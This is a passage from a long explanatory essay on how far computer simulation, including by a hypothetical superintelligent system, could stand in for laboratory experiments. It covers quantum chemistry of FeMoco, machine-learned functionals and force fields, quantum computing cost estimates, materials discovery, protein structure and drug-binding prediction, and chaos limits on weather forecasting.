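Chains like these are easy to simulate. The FeMo-cofactor, or FeMoco, is much harder. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms, a molybdenum atom and lighter atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many researchers thought ordinary computers could not simulate it. Its standard model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals (the regions they can occupy), which allows roughly $10^{35}$ arrangements. An earlier calculation had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reduced the estimated uncertainty to about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for "chemical accuracy".

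They did this mainly by understanding the problem better. They realised that the cluster has 78,750 competing states by a simple count, but that each is fairly simple once the calculation starts from suitable orbitals. They therefore ranked the candidates using hundreds of less computationally demanding calculations and used the more demanding methods only on the best. Optimists expect a superintelligent system to make this kind of progress often. However, the final answer depends on extrapolation, since the lowest energy they strictly established is still 8.76 kilocalories per mole above their estimate. The model also leaves out many orbitals and the movement of the surrounding protein, and a laboratory can't measure its total energy.

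The sceptics are right that accuracy has a limit, but nobody knows where it is, and current methods probably aren't close to it. Their point about missing information is harder to answer. Even a system that could solve the equation exactly for pure silicon couldn't give the precise band gap of a particular block without knowing its temperature, the pressure on it and which impurities it contains.

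### What the hardness proofs rule out

Some results in computer science appear to support a stricter limit. Troyer and Wiese, in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations*, a paper from 2005, studied methods that sample arrangements of particles at random. This works well when every arrangement contributes a positive amount. Swapping two electrons flips the sign of the wavefunction, so for electrons some contributions are negative and nearly cancel the rest. With $M$ samples, the relative error grows as

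$$\frac{e^{\beta N \Delta f}}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\beta$ is larger at lower temperatures and $\Delta f$ depends on the system. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Troyer and Wiese proved that a general cure would also solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that.

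In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved that a fast, sufficiently accurate formula for DFT's universal functional would make it possible to quickly solve every problem in QMA. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, and it contains problems that are probably hard even for quantum computers. Even a superintelligent system therefore almost certainly could not find one formula that is fast and highly accurate for every possible arrangement of electrons.

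But these results are about the worst cases. Troyer and Wiese used a magnet with random couplings, and Schuch and Verstraete encoded a hard problem in a separate magnetic field at each point of a lattice. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) removes the need for magnetic fields, but its proof encodes the problem in an artificial set of orbitals instead. A battery electrode is unlikely to contain such a problem. If a real material did contain one, it might never settle into its lowest-energy state as it cooled, and then that state wouldn't describe the material.

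The difficulty also depends on the required accuracy. Schuch and Verstraete's proof applies when the permitted error must shrink as the number of electrons grows, and they point out that much lower accuracy is typically enough in practice. *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010) proposes asking instead how quickly the computation grows with the number of electrons for a fixed, acceptable error. The proofs leave that question open for typical materials. There is also no known general test for telling hard cases from easy ones, according to *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016), so researchers find out largely by trying.

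### Learned functionals

Machine learning has already improved the approximate term in DFT. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical energies, the popular hybrid functional B3LYP has a weighted average error of 6.38 kilocalories per mole, and ωB97M-V, one of the best hybrids, has 3.23. DM21, a neural network that DeepMind published in 2021, reached 3.97, although its training data included parts of the benchmark. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 2.80 for Microsoft's Skala, whose developers removed from its training data the molecules that matched the test set.

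Skala is also faster than the hybrids. On a graphics processor, Skala's part of the calculation takes at most 30% longer than that of a good fast functional, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala. Better accuracy had almost always required more computation, so Skala is evidence that existing approximations were not the best possible.

An error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole is still too large for many purposes. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 changes it about 160-fold. Calculations with errors of this size are often good enough to rank candidates, but not to replace the experiment when the speed matters.

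Training data limit what Skala can do. It learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of which Microsoft computed with slow wavefunction methods that are usually accurate to within 1 kilocalorie per mole. When its developers trained it only on molecules at rest and along reaction paths, its predicted molecular shapes were no better than those from older functionals that need little computation. Adding about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules made the shapes about as accurate as those from the best hybrids. Data are much scarcer for transition metals such as iron, and for strongly correlated systems, where many arrangements of the electrons matter at once. Luise and colleagues say that producing enough accurate data for these will need scientific and computational advances. FeMoco is one of these systems, and Zhai and colleagues needed a specialised method to get one reliable energy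 for it.

Solids are another test, because Skala's training data contained only molecules and atoms. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, compared its band gaps with experiment for 15 materials:

| Method | Average band-gap error |
|---|---|
| LDA | 1.41 eV |
| PBE, a widely used cheap functional | 1.18 eV |
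| HSE, a hybrid often used for solids | 0.435 eV |
| Skala | 0.432 eV |

Skala matched the hybrid on band gaps without being trained on any solids. That is impressive extrapolation, but the result is still far from the sceptics' 1%, given that silicon's gap is only about 1.1 eV. Skala did less well on the spacing of atoms in crystals, underestimating it in all ten solids tested. The band-gap comparison also used crystal structures from experiments, so it didn't test whether Skala could predict a gap without any measurement of the material.

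The measurements are uncertain too. Published values for the band gap of boron arsenide include 1.46 and 1.82 eV, and the choice between them reverses the ranking of Skala and HSE. This test could not show that a new functional is better than HSE until someone measured boron arsenide more reliably.

### Learned interatomic potentials

Even a fast functional is too slow to follow millions of atoms over millions of time steps, so researchers use machine-learned force fields, also called interatomic potentials. Meta's OMol25 dataset, released in 2025, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecular systems of up to 350 atoms and took about six billion processor-hours to compute. Force fields trained on such data can be about 10,000 times faster than DFT.

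Such networks reproduce the errors of the functional used to compute their training data, which for OMol25 is ωB97M-V. Meta's UMA models learned from about half a billion structures. Their training data for molecules, catalysts and solids came from different functionals, so users have to choose which set of calculations the model should imitate.

Learned potentials can also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. In 2024 a group at Berkeley found that three general-purpose potentials, trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions, systematically underestimated the forces at surfaces and defects. A small amount of extra data corrected much of the error. Because a computer can generate that data, more intelligence and computing power could solve this problem without a laboratory, at least up to the accuracy of DFT.

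### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, so it can represent a wavefunction without writing out its exponentially many numbers. With enough error correction, a procedure called phase estimation could determine the energy. FeMoco has become the standard test problem, usually in versions with 54 or 76 orbitals. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the estimated work before anyone has built a machine that could run them. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) traces the fall for the smaller version from about $10^{15}$ of the most demanding operations to $3.4 \times 10^8$, although the newer method needs 1,137 error-corrected qubits instead of 111.

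Each error-corrected qubit may require thousands of physical qubits. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) recalculates one set of estimates, by Low and colleagues, to within 3%. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) assumes trapped ions. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a newer design whose hardware suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

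| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | 54 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues | 76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 33 hours |
| Cat qubits | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

No machine can yet run any of these calculations. Like most such estimates, the cat-qubit figures also exclude the preparation of the starting state, a step that is central to the dispute over how much quantum computers would help.

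Phase estimation finds the lowest energy only if the quantum computer starts in a state that already resembles the true lowest-energy state. If a fraction $S^2$ of the starting state matches the true one, the computer needs about $1/S^2$ attempts. For FeMoco, Lee and colleagues found that the best simple starting state has an $S^2$ of about $10^{-7}$, which implies around ten million attempts. A better starting state would reduce that number, but it usually has to be found with an ordinary computer, and a method good enough to find it may also be good enough to calculate the energy. Lee and colleagues concluded that evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found".

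Supporters of quantum computing reply that even without an exponential advantage, a machine that was a thousand times faster on a few important molecules would be valuable. Lee and colleagues accept that such a speedup may be possible. The case for an exponential advantage is stronger for simulating how electrons move over time, which their study didn't cover.

Koh and colleagues estimate that calculating one FeMoco energy on a quantum computer would cost about $230,000 if an hour on the whole machine cost $7,000, which they consider optimistic. Ordinary computers would be cheaper for six of the seven systems they compared. The result for FeMoco depends on how one extrapolates the unfinished classical calculation.

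They also found errors in published reference energies for an enzyme that breaks down drugs, in two cases of about 14 and 20 kilocalories per mole. Such errors can occur because a calculation can pass strict convergence checks even though it has settled on the wrong state, as their own tests showed. They caught the mistakes with a different method that gave a lower energy. For this kind of problem, a lower energy is provably closer to the truth, so they could tell which answer was better without a laboratory experiment.

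### Superconductors predicted before they were made

Some predictions of new materials have been very successful. In 2014 a Chinese group calculated that a compound of sulphur and hydrogen, H₃S, would superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, below 191–204 kelvin at about two million times atmospheric pressure. The next year experimenters in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulphide (H₂S). They had tried H₂S because a different calculation predicted that it would superconduct, though only up to about 80 kelvin. Later work identified H₃S, formed when the H₂S broke down under pressure, as the compound responsible.

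Lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀, followed a similar course. A 2017 calculation predicted that it would superconduct up to 274–286 kelvin at 210 gigapascals, and experiments two years later found superconductivity up to about 250 kelvin at 170 gigapascals. These hydrides suit simulation unusually well because their crystal structures are simple and physicists have a theory of how vibrating atoms make electrons pair up in them. Physicists have no such agreed theory for the copper-based superconductors, which experimenters discovered in 1986 without a prediction.

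Simulation was most useful here for choosing which compounds to try to make, because each attempt involves squeezing a tiny sample between diamonds. It was less reliable at predicting which compounds would form. The same 2017 study predicted that the yttrium hydride YH₁₀ would superconduct above room temperature, but experimenters who compressed yttrium and hydrogen found other compounds instead.

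### Stable crystals and how to make them

The largest set of predicted materials comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project published in 2023. The project used neural networks to propose crystals and estimate their energies, checked the promising ones with DFT, and trained the networks further on the results. It reported 2.2 million new structures and identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are sensible.

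In these calculations, a crystal is stable if no other crystal, or mixture of crystals, with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The calculation usually assumes absolute zero and perfectly ordered atoms, and it doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystal. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts for billions of years. A stable crystal may also never form if another one forms faster.

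The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to synthesize predicted materials as powders. Its software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and a machine-learning model identified the products from X-ray patterns. In 2023 the team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Most of the targets came from the Materials Project, an older database of calculations, rather than directly from GNoME.

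Chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the calculated structure had different metals in separate, orderly positions, while the real sample was probably a known compound in which the metals share positions at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully.

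Ignoring disorder is a model error that better simulation could partly correct. Heat favours disorder. When two metals share positions equally at 1,000°C, the mixing lowers the free energy by about 0.08 eV per shared position, enough to outweigh many of the small energy differences that decide which crystal is stable. Programs can include this effect, but they must then compare many arrangements for each compound.

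Simulating the recipe itself is much harder. Simulating four hours in a furnace would take about $10^{19}$ time steps of one femtosecond, and the result depends on the size of the powder grains, how well they touch and what forms first. Coarser models can skip most of the steps, but they need the rate of each reaction, and chemists have measured few of these rates. Learning from past recipes is also hard because chemists rarely publish failed attempts. Laboratories that record every attempt, as the A-Lab and newer autonomous ones can, can collect the missing data, but this requires more experiments.

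## Simulating proteins and the binding of drugs

The short time steps that make a furnace hard to simulate are also an obstacle in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, and most drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. Folding, flexing and binding all follow from the forces between atoms, so a computer could in principle simulate them atom by atom, but the most successful method for predicting protein shapes doesn't simulate folding.

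### The time-scale problem

Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate moving atoms. The program starts with a position and velocity for every atom in the protein and the water around it. It calculates the force on each atom from a force field, usually a simpler one than the networks that imitate quantum calculations. This is a formula for the energy $U$ that treats chemical bonds roughly as springs and adds the attraction and repulsion between other atoms. The program then moves every atom a tiny distance and starts again. One common rule for the new position of atom $i$, with mass $m_i$, is

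$$r_i(t+\Delta t) = 2r_i(t) - r_i(t-\Delta t) + \frac{F_i(t)}{m_i}\,\Delta t^2, \qquad F_i = -\nabla_i U$$

The step $\Delta t$ has to be short because a hydrogen atom vibrates against its neighbour about once every 10 femtoseconds, and with longer steps the simulated atoms fly apart. Most programs hold those bonds at a fixed length and use steps of about two femtoseconds. The quickest proteins fold in microseconds, but many take milliseconds or longer. Simulating one millisecond requires

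$$\frac{10^{-3}\ \text{s}}{2\times10^{-15}\ \text{s}} = 5\times10^{11}\ \text{steps}$$

The computer must take these steps in order, because the forces at each step depend on where the previous one left the atoms, so the work can't be split among half a trillion computers taking one step each. A larger machine can divide the atoms among its processors, but the processors then have to exchange the atoms' positions at every step, and beyond some point the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

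The company D. E. Shaw Research builds supercomputers, called Anton, with custom chips for this one task. Shaw and Moraes (2021) reported in *Anton 3* that a 512-node machine could simulate a million atoms for 100 microseconds per day, over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. With two-femtosecond steps, that is about 580,000 steps a second. At that speed, simulating a millisecond takes ten days, and simulating a second would take 27 years. Most researchers have much less computing power. Madrid (2025), in *NOW OPEN*, invited biomedical researchers to apply for time on the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's Anton 3, which simulates several million atoms at microseconds per day.

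Better hardware could go faster, but light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so even a very compact computer might at best complete a step in about a nanosecond. At that rate, simulating one second would take six days. Some drugs stay in their binding pockets for hours, and simulating one hour would take 57 years.

Researchers can reduce the number of steps a simulation needs. Making the hydrogen atoms artificially heavier slows their vibration and allows steps of four femtoseconds. Coarse-graining speeds up simulations more. The Martini force field, for example, replaces up to four heavy atoms with one bead, which makes a simulation about a thousand times faster. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) used Martini to build a model of a very simple bacterium from 561 million beads, representing more than six billion atoms,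 although the available software could not yet run it. But Martini can't show a protein changing its local folds, so it is little help in simulating folding. Researchers can also run many short simulations at once and combine them statistically, provided that the runs together cover all the important intermediate shapes.

Simulations that use fairly simple physics can reproduce how some small proteins fold, if they run for enough steps. In 2011 David Shaw's group used an earlier Anton supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins of up to 80 amino acids, which folded repeatedly into shapes close to those that experimenters had measured. Typical human proteins are several times longer, and many fold far more slowly.

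### How AlphaFold avoided the calculation

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. It takes the protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one then often needs a compensating mutation at the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 experimentally determined structures and outputs a position for each atom. This typically takes minutes to hours on a single graphics processor.

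The evidence that protein structure prediction works came from CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, and teams predict the structures from the proteins' sequences alone. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind later released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins.

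AlphaFold is the strongest precedent for large gains from better simulators. Simulating the folding of most proteins was hopelessly slow, and AlphaFold made it unnecessary for predicting their structures. A forecast made in 2010 from the number of time steps required would have been far too pessimistic. A superintelligent system might well find similar shortcuts for other problems that look infeasible now.

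AlphaFold depended on much earlier laboratory work. Experimenters had been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Replacing the 170,000 structures would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each. Genome sequencing had supplied the evolutionary records. The problem was also unusually well defined, since a prediction is a list of coordinates that anyone can compare with the measured ones. Every two years, CASP showed which ideas worked. A more capable system might have managed with fewer structures, but nobody knows how many fewer.

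AlphaFold 2 also predicts less than a full simulation would. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several. It doesn't show how quickly a protein folds or moves, or how it behaves in a cell, where other molecules attach to it and alter it. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations which found that AlphaFold 2's predictions are useful hypotheses but don't replace experimental structures. Stevens and colleagues had AlphaFold 2 predictions for all the proteins in their bacterium, but only as single chains, so they still needed experimental structures for the transport machinery in its membrane, which consists of several chains fitted together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict such complexes, and also proteins with drugs attached.

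### Predicting a range of shapes

A protein spends more time in shapes with lower free energy. If two shapes differ in free energy by $\Delta G$, it spends $e^{\Delta G/RT}$ times as long in the lower-energy one, where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. Molecular dynamics can measure this ratio only if the simulation runs long enough for the protein to switch back and forth many times.

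Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, is a surrogate model that generates a protein's shapes directly, in roughly the proportions that a very long simulation would give. Its developers trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics, and laboratory measurements of protein stability. It produces thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor. Its reported errors in free-energy differences are about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). That is good for the field but, as with reaction speeds, an error of this size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five.

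The stability measurements correct some of the errors that BioEmu has because of the force fields used in its training simulations. BioEmu generates each shape separately, so it doesn't show how long the protein takes to change from one shape to another. The first version also handled only single chains, without drugs.

Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes drugs in its predictions. According to *Boltz-2* (Passaro and colleagues, 2025), it can predict a range of shapes as well as a single structure. When Wan and colleagues ran it with thousands of compounds, it predicted a single shape for the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, very close to the one measured with X-rays. For tankyrase 2, a target for cancer drugs, it predicted several shapes, most of them about 1 ångström from the measured one. The variety may be real, since proteins adjust to the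 molecules they bind, but confirming it would take new experimental structures.

### Calculating how tightly a drug binds

A drug designer needs to know how tightly a molecule binds as well as where it sits. Chemists express this tightness as a binding free energy, and lowering it by 1.4 kcal/mol makes a drug bind about ten times more tightly at room temperature. Simulating a drug leaving its pocket could take far too long, but the free energy depends only on the starting and final states. A simulation can therefore use any route between them, including one that no real molecule could follow.

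Free-energy perturbation uses such a route to compare two similar drugs, A and B. It gradually turns A into B, once in the protein's pocket and once in water. The difference in binding is

$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G^{\text{pocket}}_{A\to B} - \Delta G^{\text{water}}_{A\to B}$$

The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the formula for each term:

$$\Delta G_{A\to B} = -k_BT\,\ln\left\langle e^{-(U_B-U_A)/k_BT}\right\rangle_A$$

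The program simulates A and, for each arrangement of atoms it visits, calculates how much the energy would change if A were suddenly B. The angle brackets denote the average over those arrangements. If A and B are very different, hardly any of the arrangements suit B and the average is unreliable, so programs make the change in small stages. *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (Ross, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used at least 12 stages, usually of 20 nanoseconds each. A stage of that length takes only five million steps, and the stages can run side by side, so the method largely avoids the time-scale problem.

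Ross and colleagues tested FEP+, a leading commercial program, on 1,237 compounds. Its predictions of the difference in binding energy between two compounds were typically off by 1.25 kcal/mol, or about a factor of eight in binding strength. *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (2026) reports average errors across eight proteins of 1.15 kcal/mol for FEP+, 1.50 for the open-source OpenFE and 1.66 for Garnet, a new learned force field.

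FEP+ probably does worse in real projects than in Ross and colleagues' tests. They worked for Schrödinger, which sells FEP+, and took most of their test cases from earlier publications, which tend to feature proteins on which the method did well. They also knew the measured answers while preparing the inputs. For tankyrase 2, including alternative charge states of some compounds cut the error from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol. A chemist with a deadline might not have thought of that, though an AI system could check every such possibility. *Estimation of Absolute Binding Free Energies for Drugs That Bind Multiple Proteins* gives the best current error as about 1 kcal/mol when all compounds carry the same charge, but reports that variations of several kcal/mol are typical across large datasets.

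### Measurement noise hides further progress

Laboratory measurements of binding disagree too. Ross and colleagues collected studies that tested the same compounds on the same protein in at least two different ways. The two tests' measurements of the difference in binding between two compounds typically differed by 0.91 kcal/mol. Repeats of the same test varied by only 0.23 kcal/mol, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the kinds of test, which repetition doesn't reduce. In one earlier study, the choice of container distorted a compound's measured strength because the compound stuck to glass but not to plastic. For one series of compounds, two methods disagreed by more than 2.5 kcal/mol.

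This noise limits how accurate anyone can show a model to be. Suppose a model's own error is typically $m$, the measurement's error is typically $e$, and the two are independent. The model will then appear to be wrong by

$$\sqrt{m^2+e^2}$$

If both tests contribute equally to the 0.91 disagreement, each test's error $e$ is $0.91/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.64 kcal/mol. A perfect model would still appear wrong by 0.64. Reducing a model's own error from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower its apparent error from 0.81 to 0.65, but a further reduction to 0.01 would lower the apparent error only to 0.64. A superintelligent system could therefore build a binding simulator that is much more accurate than anyone could confirm, and drug companies would lack the record of success they need before skipping the experiment. Lowering this limit would require better measurements, which have to be made in a laboratory.

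FEP+ hasn't reached this limit. By the same calculation, its own error is about 1.07 kcal/mol. Its predictions were within 1 kcal/mol of the measurement in 57.5% of comparisons, while two laboratory tests were that close to each other in 83%.

Some errors in binding data can be corrected without a laboratory. *RUBY* (2026), Genesis Molecular AI's report on its binding predictor, describes an audit of 5.9 million measurements from public databases. Two of the databases had assigned 885 compounds from one patent to the wrong protein, because the intended target, FLAP, has a similar name to an unrelated enzyme, flap endonuclease 1. Because of the audit, Genesis removed or withheld 8.4% of the data. Genesis could check only records whose original documents were openly accessible. A superintelligent system could check everything ever published, but it could not recover the correct value of a concentration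 that somebody measured wrongly and never checked.

### Learned predictors of binding

Newer systems estimate binding strength with a neural network instead of a simulation. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per compound on one graphics processor. Its developers presented it as the first AI model to overcome the trade-off between the accuracy of free-energy perturbation and the speed of cruder methods. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, claimed in February that its new system, IsoDDE, can surpass free-energy perturbation without an experimental structure of the protein.

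The table shows how strongly predictions correlated with measured binding, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. OpenFE is a public collection of 58 series of related compounds, and the CASP16 column covers two proteins from the 2024 round of CASP. The last column covers eight laboratory tests from drug projects that Genesis was running with the company Incyte.

| Method | OpenFE | CASP16 | Live drug projects |
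|---|---|---|---|
| RUBY | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| IsoDDE | 0.73 | 0.75 | Not tested |
| FEP+ | 0.72 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Boltz-2 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The Boltz-2 and IsoDDE figures for the two public benchmarks come from their own developers, and Genesis Molecular AI calculated the rest. The gaps between the top three on OpenFE are too small to show which is best. The drop in the last column matters more, because the public benchmarks contain proteins and compounds that researchers have studied for years, while live projects often involve new ones.

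IsoDDE impressed outside scientists, but they can't check it, because Isomorphic has not released the system or explained how it works. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University called it a major advance. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to pharmaceutical companies' private structures, so nobody outside could tell how much of the improvement came from extra data. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data were essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, thought and computing alone can bring a good deal of progress, but if the extra data were responsible, the gain came from experiments that other people had already done.

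The most independent test of binding predictors is a blind one, such as the CASP16 round, in which entrants had to rank compounds before the measurements were published. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the best entry scored 0.42. The assessors estimated that noise in the measurements would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.73. The rankings did not improve when entrants were then given the experimental structures, so knowing the correct shape was not enough. IsoDDE, Boltz-2 and RUBY were all scored on the test after the round had ended. To prevent leaks, Genesis excluded measurements made since the start of 2023 and proteins similar to those in the test from RUBY's public training data, but a retrospective score is still weaker evidence than a blind one.

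### Memorised complexes and unfamiliar proteins

A network can score well on a test by remembering similar cases from its training data. The Runs N' Poses benchmark measures this for predictions of how drugs sit in their protein pockets. It contains 2,600 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, all newer than the models' training data, and rates how closely each resembles something in that data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in their pockets. An earlier comparison, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024), also found that AlphaFold 3 and similar models generally beat older software but struggled when a molecule bound in a new way. Isomorphic Labs reports more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. If that result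 holds up, better models can partly overcome the reliance on memorisation.

Predictions of binding strength show signs of the same problem. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) summarises several independent tests of Boltz-2. On a varied set of ten proteins, it barely outperformed ordinary docking programs, which fit a molecule into a pocket and score the fit with a rough formula. It was clearly better at separating molecules that bind from those that don't. But its predicted strength hardly changed when testers moved the molecule to a different position or mutated the amino acids lining the pocket, though either change should greatly affect binding in a real protein. *STORM* (2026) describes a model that uses no three-dimensional structures and does about as well as Boltz-2 on three public benchmarks, which suggests that patterns in the sequences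 and chemical formulas are enough to score well on them.

But Boltz-2 does more than repeat its training data. The chemist Xi Chen found a molecule whose measured strengths against two proteins had been swapped in a public database. Boltz-2 had trained on the swapped values, but its predictions did not reproduce the mistake.

Wan and colleagues compared Boltz-2 with ESMACS, their own group's simulation method, which is less exact than free-energy perturbation. Over more than 38,000 compounds, the correlation between the two methods' predictions was 0.24 for the COVID-19 protease and 0.45 for tankyrase 2. Among the 100 compounds Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, it was close to zero. They concluded that Boltz-2 can't reliably pick out the best candidates. But when they compared both methods with laboratory measurements for tankyrase 2, the correlation was 0.77 for Boltz-2 and 0.23 for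 ESMACS, so disagreement with ESMACS is weak evidence against Boltz-2. The 0.77 is also hard to interpret, because Boltz-2 was trained on the measurements that were in the database before June 2023.

More troublingly, they found that Boltz-2's confidence score was above 0.8 out of 1 for every protease compound, even though it placed about 11% of them far from the pocket for which chemists had chosen or designed them. Two runs on the same compound could also differ by about 1.5 kcal/mol. The confidence scores therefore offer little help in deciding which predictions to trust, which a user would need to know before skipping an experiment.

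In the live projects, Genesis also let each model adjust to earlier results from the same laboratory test before predicting results for compounds tested at least four weeks later. On the compounds that qualified for this comparison, RUBY's correlation was 0.70 and Boltz-2's was 0.49. RUBY's errors were smallest for compounds that closely resembled ones the laboratory had already measured.

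## How far ahead simulations of weather, turbulence and other chaotic systems can predict

A binding calculation averages over the many positions that atoms might take, so it doesn't need to predict where each atom will be at a given moment. A weather forecaster, however, has to predict the state of the atmosphere on a particular day. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, there is a limit to how far ahead better equations and faster computers can extend such forecasts.

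### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if its motion stays within bounds but nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. After a time $t$, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows to

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

The constant $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is larger when errors grow faster. Growth stops once the error reaches $\Delta$, the typical error of a guess from the system's long-run statistics, such as the average weather for the time of year. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ gives the prediction horizon:

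$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is $(\ln 2)/2$, or about 0.35 per day, and a starting measurement ten times more accurate extends the prediction horizon by $(\ln 10)/\lambda$, or about 6.6 days. Extending it by another 6.6 days would require a measurement a hundred times more accurate than the original. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. Flaws in the equations also shorten the horizon, because they add new errors at every step and those errors grow too.

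According to this formula, good enough measurements could extend a forecast as far as anyone liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere doesn't work this way. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger swirls. In the standard theory of turbulence, the time a swirl takes to change falls to about 63% each time its size halves. If errors take a time $\tau$ to spread into the largest swirls from those half their size, then errors that begin in arbitrarily tiny swirls reach the largest after

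$$\tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

If $\tau$ were five days, no measurement could extend the forecast beyond about 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller swirls would always lengthen the forecast, but by less each time. Researchers often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit, rather than for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

Lorenz estimated from a simplified model that weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to an earlier study, from 1966, which extrapolated from errors that doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. The paper also cites recent work arguing that Lorenz's model leaves out processes too important for its estimate to be reliable, a criticism Lorenz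 later acknowledged.

### The measured limit for weather

More realistic simulations have given similar answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used two modern global models in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). According to Penn State's summary, forecasts of daily mid-latitude weather are reliable for nine or ten days, the limit is about two weeks, and new technology could add four or five days of reliable forecasts over the coming decades. Gaining those days would require a nearly perfect model and reducing uncertainty in the starting state to about a tenth of today's level.

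Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), looked for the limit by running groups of five forecasts from slightly different starting states in ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. They repeated this with smaller and smaller differences, from today's level of uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the differences were about a tenth of today's uncertainty, then levelled off at about 12–13 days. The exact figure depends on how much disagreement between forecasts a user will tolerate.

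In high-resolution simulations, tiny errors grow fastest in storms, where rising moist air releases heat, and the pattern of clouds becomes completely different within 6–12 hours. Waves carry the errors outwards, and over about two weeks the errors grow until they affect weather patterns across the planet.

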